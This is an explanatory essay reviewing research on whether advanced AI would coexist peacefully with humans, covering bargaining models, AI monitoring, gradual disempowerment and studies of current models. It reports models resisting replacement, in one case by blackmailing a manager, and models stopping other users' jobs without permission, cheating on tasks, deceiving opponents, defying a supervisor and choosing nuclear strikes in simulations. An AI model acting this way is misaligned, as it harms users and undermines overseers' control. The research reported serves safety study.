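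Smith's argument seems reasonable while chips remain scarce, which could be many years. It is less reassuring if a machine can build its own chip factories. American farmers could still have found tasks at which a horse had a comparative advantage over a tractor, but horses and mules ate the crops from more than a fifth of the country's cropland, and that land became more valuable for other uses.

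In Mohseni's model, the share of resources people could get through trade is at most the share of output an AI would lose without their help. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, it would give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep them working, so trade could leave them better off. If it would lose only 5%, it would offer at most 5%, and they would end up worse off. Making the AI more productive doesn't change the limit, because this raises what it can make with people and without them by the same proportion.

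Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI that bargains well will pay people only enough to keep them working. Competition between AI systems would raise the payment, but not above the value people add. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another. A small group that controls the only source of advanced chips could do well while everyone else did badly.

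Some very unequal partnerships last. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside other cells for well over a billion years. But most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done.

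Mohseni accepts the important objection that a machine that doesn't need people might also have no reason to hurt them. If it can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they lose nothing when trade ends. But this would not protect them from a machine that always wants more resources. Mohseni is also asking whether people would be better off than before AI, a higher standard than survival. A machine that offered them 5% instead of 10% would make them poorer but might not kill anyone.

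Thompson suggests that people could offer a self-sufficient machine something in return for limiting its pollution or other side effects. They would not need to offer much if the machine lost little by changing its methods. But a machine that needs nothing from people may not want anything they have.

People could also bargain through their ability to do damage. In Mohseni's model, people can secure their 10% even from an AI that no longer needs them, if they can destroy more than 10% of what it could produce. Such deterrence would get harder as the AI grew, because sabotage that would ruin an AI with three data centres might hardly affect one with three thousand.

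### What law could add

Buyers and sellers often face commitment problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives credit cards and consumer protection laws as examples of solutions, since they let people buy from strangers who might otherwise take the money and send nothing. If a court could make an AI keep its promises, the binding deal in the two-period example would become possible and neither side would have to fight. The court would need enough power in the second period to enforce a promise made in the first.

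Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use the law as well as obey or break it. An agent that buys market data, for instance, may want to sue a supplier who fails to deliver, which would give it an interest in courts that work. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could rely on this interest. If AI systems use property law to keep the peace among themselves, they may hesitate to weaken it by robbing humans, who could live on the income from what they own.

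The history of colonisation is a reason to doubt Hanson's argument. The settlers in Tasmania relied on courts and property law in disputes with each other, but gave Aboriginal people's land no such protection. This did not make the settlers' own titles less secure. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while ignoring ours, especially if the two were easy to tell apart. The argument would be stronger if human and AI ownership were thoroughly mixed, for example through shares in the same companies, so that nobody could confiscate one without disrupting the other.

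Kolt also expects AI to help write, interpret and enforce the law. This could make enforcement faster and cheaper, and may be unavoidable if human officials can't follow what AI systems are doing. But people would then depend on the AI systems that run the courts. Mohseni makes the same point about any law that still binds AI after people have lost their bargaining power. Either another AI enforces the law, and people depend on that AI's concern for them, or the restraint is part of the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment.

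Mohseni shows how enforcement by AI could break down. Suppose that well-behaved AI systems leave 10% of resources to people, that badly behaved ones keep everything, and that systems with more resources spread faster. Monitors catch a badly behaved system half the time and take away 30% of its resources, so it loses 15% on average. That is more than the 10% it gains, so badly behaved systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they catch fewer offenders as more of them go bad. In this example, once more than a third of the systems are badly behaved, they gain more by keeping everything than they lose in penalties, so they spread faster and displace the well-behaved ones.

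Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, and agreeing on binding terms while people can still halt the development of more powerful AI. The terms might include limits built into the AI's hardware, or human control over part of the chip supply. An AI that wanted to avoid war with people would have its own reason to accept such limits early, since they would make its promises believable. The limits would have to keep working after the AI became more intelligent than the people who designed them.

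## What humans would keep under a peaceful superintelligence

Even if a superintelligence never uses force against people, whether because of its values or because peace serves its interests, people could still lose a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is going. The loss is permanent if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. People can rely on machines without being disempowered in this way, since they delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to change them.

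The table compares six ways of living with such machines.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What protects people | If the AI changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept dependants | The AI | Its goodwill | People have no remedy |
| AI with maternal concern | The AI, for people's benefit | A lasting concern for people, which developers build in | People have no remedy |
| Obedient tool | Whoever gives the orders | The AI's obedience and the decency of its owners | Owners switch it off, if they still can |
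| Legal equal | People and AI systems, under shared laws | Courts and property | Courts intervene, if they are strong enough |
| Separation | Each side, in its own territory | Distance and the AI's restraint | People have little defence |
| Merger | People with machine parts | Belonging to the stronger side | It depends on which part controls the other |

### Pets and children

Son's goldfish are well-kept dependants. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a more attractive form of dependence, in which machines called Minds run a society where people live for centuries, have everything they need and can leave if they like. But the Minds make most of the important decisions, and people's comfort depends on the Minds continuing to like them.

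Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, wants something more dependable. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts. He said a baby controlling its mother was the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

The baby's control is very limited. It can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. Most parents also expect their children to grow up and run their own lives, while humanity might always remain the baby. Maternal care, which natural selection produced, sometimes fails, as Gómez and colleagues' records of abandoned young show. Developers would have to train an AI to care for humans, and they have no reliable way to check that they have succeeded.

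At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton himself also asked whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Häggström's reasoning about goals offers some hope that it would. A machine that judges a change by its present goals would not want to stop caring, just as few mothers would take a pill that made them stop loving their children. But by the same reasoning, a machine with a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for people would keep that idea.

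Even a peaceful superintelligence might not leave people in charge. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes a September interview in which Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live better. He thought a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it. But he added that "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done.

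Hinton isn't relying on the maternal idea alone. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he told Kennedy that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

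### Obedience or good judgement

An obedient AI would leave decisions to the people it obeys. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared this approach with giving an AI good character. They wrote three sets of principles, had a language model criticise and rewrite answers to fit each set, and trained other models on the rewritten answers. The "virtuous" set drew on Aristotle's account of a flourishing life and encouraged honesty, justice, autonomy and a sense of one's own worth. The "subordinate" set drew on his notorious account of the natural slave and required the AI to take its goals from humans. The "generic" set called for the AI to be helpful and harmless.

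The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on matters such as gaining power or escaping human monitoring. The virtuous models gave worrying answers most often and the subordinate models least often. Further training on the virtuous principles also made a generic model's answers more worrying, while training on the subordinate principles made them less so.

To see whether behaviour matched the answers, the team gave larger models jobs in imaginary organisations. In 240 scenarios, a model read staff emails about a plan that affected it, such as replacing it or requiring it to seek approval before acting. The virtuous models resisted these plans more often than the subordinate models did. But the subordinate models behaved worse when the team tested whether models would help with weapons, cybercrime or harassment.

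Del Pinal and colleagues use "existential risk" in an unusual sense, to mean dispositions that would make a very capable AI more autonomous and better able to control people, whatever its ultimate goals. They did not estimate the chance of extinction. They accept that a virtuous superintelligence might decide to let people flourish, but they worry that whether we flourished "would not be entirely up to us".

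The paper's title is therefore more alarming than its results. In the email test, a model counted as resisting whether it blackmailed a manager or merely asked for the decision to be reconsidered, as a good employee might. The virtuous principles also included an instruction to value autonomy, so it is unsurprising that the models did. Principles that combined honesty and justice with a willingness to accept correction might have done better on both kinds of test.

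Obedience still involves a trade-off, because an AI that obeys against its own judgement will sometimes carry out bad orders, while one that can refuse them must sometimes trust its own judgement over ours, which risks wrongly overriding us. With a superintelligence, either mistake could be enormous. An obedient one could give a dictator police and soldiers who never refuse an order, so its obedience would protect people only if somebody could also restrain its owners.

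### Equals, neighbours and hybrids

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights would make them something like legal equals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a related legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp". It considers the objection that A-corps could come to control much of the economy, and replies that the profits from automation will go to somebody in any case. Governments could redistribute them, and people could still vote and regulate AI.

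That reply assumes that AI systems don't get the vote. If they did, one system could make a hundred million copies of itself before an election and outvote a country. But without the vote, AI systems wouldn't really be equals. Equal rights work among people partly because people can't copy themselves.

Living apart from a superintelligence would avoid the problem of shared elections. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, live somewhat like this. India forbids outsiders to go within five nautical miles of the island, and when islanders killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018, it did not prosecute them. The islanders run their own affairs, but only because India lets them, and they have no say over the climate or the shipping around them. Humans who separated from a superintelligence would be in much the same position. They would also give up the medicines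 it could invent, and it might still inspect them in case they were building a rival.

Other people hope to keep up with machines by joining them. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly for this purpose, and its brain implants have let paralysed people control a computer by thinking. But a merged person has influence only if the human part adds something. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Today's chess programs are so good that a human partner rarely helps. A merged person could replace more and more of the slow biological part, until it was hard to say whether a human was still making the decisions. Anyone who refused the implants would still need some other protection.

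### Losing influence without a takeover

Somebody would have to choose most of these arrangements. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without anyone choosing it, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, though with many terrible exceptions. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which the researchers think may matter more, is that institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need people's taxes, and even dictatorships need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

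Next, AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officers fears that a rival's machines will act faster. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. But as people lose wages, their main source of income, companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, and whose police are machines, loses little by ignoring its citizens. Politicians might still win elections while AI systems wrote the laws and advised on every decision.

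People normally use one institution to correct another, but doing so here could make matters worse. If the government replaced lost wages with a monthly payment, for example, people would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Culture might also stop protecting people. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out because they need living people to spread them, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

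Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's spending only doubled, their share of it would fall from 70% to 1.4%, although everyone could live twice as well. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, which could happen if AI companies outbid them for land and energy and food became more than twice as expensive as a result. The team thinks this could end in human extinction.

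Their suggested remedies include requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing the income that AI generates, and giving people AI delegates to speak for them. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that reject the limits would grow faster. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

### Would people let it happen?

The best real-world evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens. Saudi Arabia better illustrates relative disempowerment, since its citizens live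 fairly well but cannot elect a national parliament.

Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It had strong democratic institutions before it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the oil money in a public fund. This supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, while governments still need their citizens. But Norway depends on its people's work and taxes, so its history can't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither.

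Pensioners are a more hopeful example. They do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and governments in many countries treat them well. However, younger voters support them partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI would have neither reason to look after people who no longer work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in Kulveit's story hardly fight back. The story's feedback loops all make things worse, whereas in history people have organised against new technologies and changed how societies use them. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people respond to what they think is coming. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose power smoothly, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because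 a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Resistance would have to come early, when AI was still making most people better off and the danger was easy to dismiss.

Another objection is that people would have their own AI advisers. If everyone had a loyal adviser as capable as any other AI, it could warn them that a new law would leave them powerless, and they could vote against it. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that such advisers would help, but argues that people would also need states and other institutions designed to empower them. One citizen's adviser might face thousands of better ones working for a government. And an adviser that faithfully serves its user's wishes gives little protection if other AI systems have shaped those wishes.

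The objection works better for a single benevolent superintelligence, which could warn everyone and hold back the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. But people would then depend on that machine to protect their influence. Gradual disempowerment seems most likely when there are many AI systems and each serves a company or government trying to stay ahead of the others.

### When every system follows its instructions

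*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how such competition can go wrong. Several AI booking services in San Francisco make phantom reservations to guarantee their own users a table, and the restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Although each system has done its job, every restaurant is soon officially full while tables stand empty, and hundreds of people can't eat out.

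Trivedi and colleagues blame the way developers build AI, which is to train it on records of the past and score it on fixed tests. Neither the records nor the tests react to what the AI does. The team calls this approach solipsistic, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. Once the system is in use, however, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The more it exploits a pattern in its training data, the faster they change their behaviour, which makes the pattern disappear.

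The team uses "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on a good stable arrangement instead of a bad one. In the restaurant example, everyone would be better off if no one made phantom bookings, but a service that stopped making them on its own would lose its users' tables. A system trained to get the best result from a fixed world has learned nothing about reaching a better arrangement with others, so improving it at its task could just make it better at phantom bookings.

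Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not simply predict how everyone would react, because nobody has data on how people respond to a machine that has never existed, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when an election forecast leads some people not to vote.

These difficulties are real, but they don't show that a superintelligence would fail. The best human negotiators reach agreements without predicting everything, and a superintelligence would have more social skill than they do. Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case of solipsistic superintelligence as an AI that can foresee everything except responses to its own deployment, so their conclusion partly follows from their definition. Their argument is more convincing as a criticism of how developers train and test AI than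 as a forecast of what any superintelligence would do.

Their other answer would hold even if the machine could predict everything. People accept court rulings they dislike partly because they could present their side and can appeal. Even a kind and well-informed superintelligence that imposed the right decision without hearing them would give them no way to object, and they might resist it or stop taking part.

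The team recommends testing AI among people and systems that adapt to it, designing institutions along with the technology, and protecting human skills. Junior radiologists who always see an AI's marks on a scan, for instance, may never learn to spot what it misses. People who lose these skills could keep the legal right to overrule a machine without being able to tell when they should.

### Should people accept a handover?

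Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Shortly before, an Anthropic employee had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and wanted technology that gives everyone more power over their own lives.

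If he is right on both points, nobody should build a machine that far beyond us until people know how to control it. But Meta is trying to develop superintelligence, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to deliver it to everyone so that no small group gains too much power. Wide access could help against a dictator or a monopoly, but it would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people and companies with equally good AI would still compete by letting it make more of their decisions.

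The best case for handing control to a superintelligence begins with how little control most people have now. An American voter casts one of about 155 million votes for president, and billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out. About 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Under their own rule, humans have also fought two world wars and built thousands of nuclear weapons. If a machine were wiser and kinder than any government, insisting on human rule would mean accepting worse decisions and more deaths to keep a power that few people use. Giving up that power need not feel degrading, just as airline passengers don't feel degraded by letting a pilot fly the plane.

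But passengers can choose another airline, and pilots answer to inspectors who understand flying. A handover to a superintelligence might be impossible to reverse, and while dictators eventually die, a machine might not. People would also have to judge its character before seeing how it used unlimited power. Control is therefore valuable as insurance, even to people who hardly ever use it.

Even if people were certain that a superintelligence was kind, they would disagree about how much to depend on it. Some think that running one's own affairs is part of a good life, while others care mainly about health, safety and company, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. Dependence is easier to defend when people can end it, as when AI designs medicines but human institutions keep control of armies, courts and the power supply. Competition would put pressure on that division, which would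 last only if people could enforce it.

### Capable systems that are not agents

People might be able to get many of the benefits of superintelligence without creating a system that could take over. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", designed to understand the world instead of acting in it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A doctor could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, and people would decide whether to test it. The system would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

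A Scientist AI could also supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if it was above a limit people had set. This would let people use agents for some jobs without having to trust the agents' values.

But someone could turn the question-answerer into an agent by connecting it to a program that repeatedly asks which action would make the most money and then carries it out. Companies would be tempted to do this, since customers pay for work as well as advice. The answers could also influence events, as election forecasts can. If training rewarded the system for being right about things its own answers affect, it might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

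The proposal doesn't prevent misuse either, because the machine could help someone build a weapon just by answering a question. Its advantage over a maternal or virtuous superintelligence is that people wouldn't have to be right about the machine's character. If the machine's advice turned out to be bad, they could stop taking it, as long as they could still manage without it.

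## How present AI systems behave in conflicts, in shared-resource games and at work

People would not have to judge the character of a Scientist AI, but customers do have to judge the character of the AI agents that companies already sell. Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, but researchers can compare present models, which differ widely in ability. If greater intelligence makes a machine more peaceful, the more capable models should start fewer simulated wars, share more and cheat less.

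### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first tests. Copies of the same language model played eight imaginary nations that dealt with each other for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tried five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

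Every model escalated at first, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and all of them built up their armed forces. In that scenario, 2% of GPT-3.5's actions were violent attacks with conventional weapons and 0.2% were nuclear attacks. The more capable GPT-4 made no attacks of either kind. This result is weak evidence that intelligence brings peace, because it may be due to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, about 7% of actions were nuclear, and one reason it gave was "We have it! Let's use it."

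The two versions of GPT-4 learned from much the same text, so the later training probably explains most of the difference between them. It could also explain why GPT-4 was more peaceful than GPT-3.5. But base models are bad at following instructions, so some of the base version's attacks may have been close to random.

Some of the attacks had a recognisable logic. In one run, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a country that had acquired nuclear weapons, and its stated reason was to remove the threat. Fearon described this motive for preventive war, in which one side attacks before the other grows too strong.

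In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. In the one exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond alerts and other nuclear signals.

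Claude went at least as far as tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

Eight of the options ranged from a small concession to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The models were good at reading and deceiving an opponent, but this did not make them any more willing to settle. Claude, for example, built trust by usually doing what it had announced when little was at stake, but most of its more aggressive moves went further than it had said they would.

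The rules of the game explain part of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a player that made concessions would usually have moved closer to defeat. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 did worse when it showed restraint. It rarely used nuclear weapons in the four games without a deadline, and it lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six.

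Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But the same model, with the same intelligence, was restrained in one setting and ruthless in another, so its restraint in the first was a poor guide to its behaviour in the second.

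### The effect of instructions

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. Instead, the players found ways to avoid war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

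League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list as Payne's did, so they could not tell which difference mattered. If they are right, the models are not especially inclined toward war. But an army that used such a model would give it something to win, and a model that is peaceful only until it can gain something by force is not peaceful in the sense used here.

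Instructions can also reduce violence. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told each nation to write down some de-escalation strategies before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks, already rare, disappeared. Making the model's choices less random cut the score by up to 48%, so some of the original violence was probably due to chance. The experiment used only one model, and someone could presumably write instructions that make it more aggressive.

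The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested models on single decisions rather than whole simulated wars. Experts wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, and eight models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios were about how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate a crisis. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. No model recommended using them more than 2% of the time.

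These rates are far below Payne's, but his models played through whole crises under rules that rewarded escalation, while Jensen's answered one question at a time. Neither study shows how often an AI would start a real nuclear war. Jensen's models were also inconsistent: when asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions on average. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

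Jensen's results give little support to the idea that more capable models are more peaceful. ERNIE 4.5 was older and weaker than several models that chose nuclear options more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of answers, more than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend a nuclear attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended an attack, yet it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A model that is restrained during a crisis may be less cooperative when countries are trying to prevent a crisis. Scale AI, which helped build the test, warns in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) against using the results to rank models. The researchers also did not collect answers from human experts for comparison.

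Better reasoning does not seem to prevent catastrophic choices either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations of 12 models in which those with stronger reasoning were no safer. The models sometimes chose catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Contributing to a common fund

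Games about sharing money test for a milder kind of selfishness than war. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing.

Suppose that four players have 100 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute to a shared fund and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 200 points. If one player keeps its 100 points and the other three contribute all of theirs, everyone receives 150 from the fund, so the player who kept its points ends up with 250. If nobody contributes, everyone is left with 100. The game is a social dilemma like the prisoner's dilemma, but with more players.

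Li and Shirado (2025) used games like this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning makes models better at mathematics and planning. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 single-round games.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
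|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 93 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model with extended thinking on or off, but the other three reasoning models had different training as well as more time to think. To separate the two effects, Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it took 15 steps, and training can't explain the drop because the model was the same throughout. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The method may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as more time to think.

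Selfish reasoning did not increase the models' earnings as a group. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. At Warwick, by contrast, the more intelligent players learned to cooperate in repeated games, but they knew how likely another round was. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

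Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens. Before contributing, each copy chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4, and o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer about 69% of the time.

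But o3-mini, a later model with adjustable reasoning effort, contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Yet its copies earned less at the highest setting, about 37 tokens a round. They would have earned 40 by contributing nothing and punishing no one, and 52 if all of them had contributed everything. They were also the most willing to punish each other, and each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim.

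Other results also count against a simple link between intelligence and selfishness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much the same when it reasoned at length, and DeepSeek's V3 seldom cooperated even without long reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite GovSim, a simulation of a shared natural resource, in which smaller models often used up the resource by taking too much. More capable models were better at avoiding this outcome, which hurt everyone.

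The kinds of problems a model has learned to reason about may matter more than how much it reasons. Developers trained the early reasoning models largely on problems with a correct answer, such as math problems. A model that treats a public goods game as another such problem will find that keeping its points gives it the highest score. This pattern fits Byrnes's worry about machines that search for whatever best achieves an objective. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

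### Agents that serve different people

A model may treat points in a game differently from something a user needs, because the points have no use outside the game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five newer models on more realistic work in 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked their own AI agent to run a queue of computing jobs overnight. The agents could message each other and shared one budget, which was too small to run all the jobs. In a comparison condition, a single agent served all the researchers.

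With Claude Opus 5, the single agent completed jobs worth 64% of the best possible total, while separate agents completed 30%. With the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

In this setting, the closest thing to taking resources by force was stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without permission. Agents based on GPT-5.6 and on Qwen3.8-max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did this about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did it about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total, perhaps because the agents stopped jobs that were less important, but the affected users had not agreed to it.

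Of the two Claude models, the more capable one was also more respectful. Across companies, how each developer trained its models seems to matter more than capability, since GPT-5.6 agents interfered far more often than agents based on either Claude model.

In another set of scenarios, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. An agent with an urgent case had to move another patient's routine appointment to a new time. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70% of urgent patients, compared with 85% for a single agent. In 80% of the separate agents' failures, at least one agent had every fact it needed by the end. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

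This seemingly peaceful reluctance to push anyone aside left urgent patients waiting, but it was easy to correct. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. That was higher than the single agent's rate, though the single agent had not received these instructions. In the computing scenarios, adding a lead agent to set priorities also helped.

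### Responsibility in teams of agents

Agents can do harm together even when they all work for the same employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that would decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a potentially fatal reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets with the data provided, so the models had to choose between safety and money. The task went either to a single agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

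The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs, and on this task the gap was largest for the more capable models. With Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.1, the team's program caught 1 to 5 percentage points fewer cases. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 59 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. So capability did not make teams reliably safer or more dangerous, and a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

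Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in a team concentrated on their own parts, while an agent working alone was more likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. These three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

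Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The experiments used only Claude models and forced a choice that many real projects avoid, but they give an example of harm without hostility. A group of AI systems that each behave well alone could still neglect people if none of the systems had the job of looking after them.

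### Cheating and other misconduct

Companies also test whether agents break rules to finish a task. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

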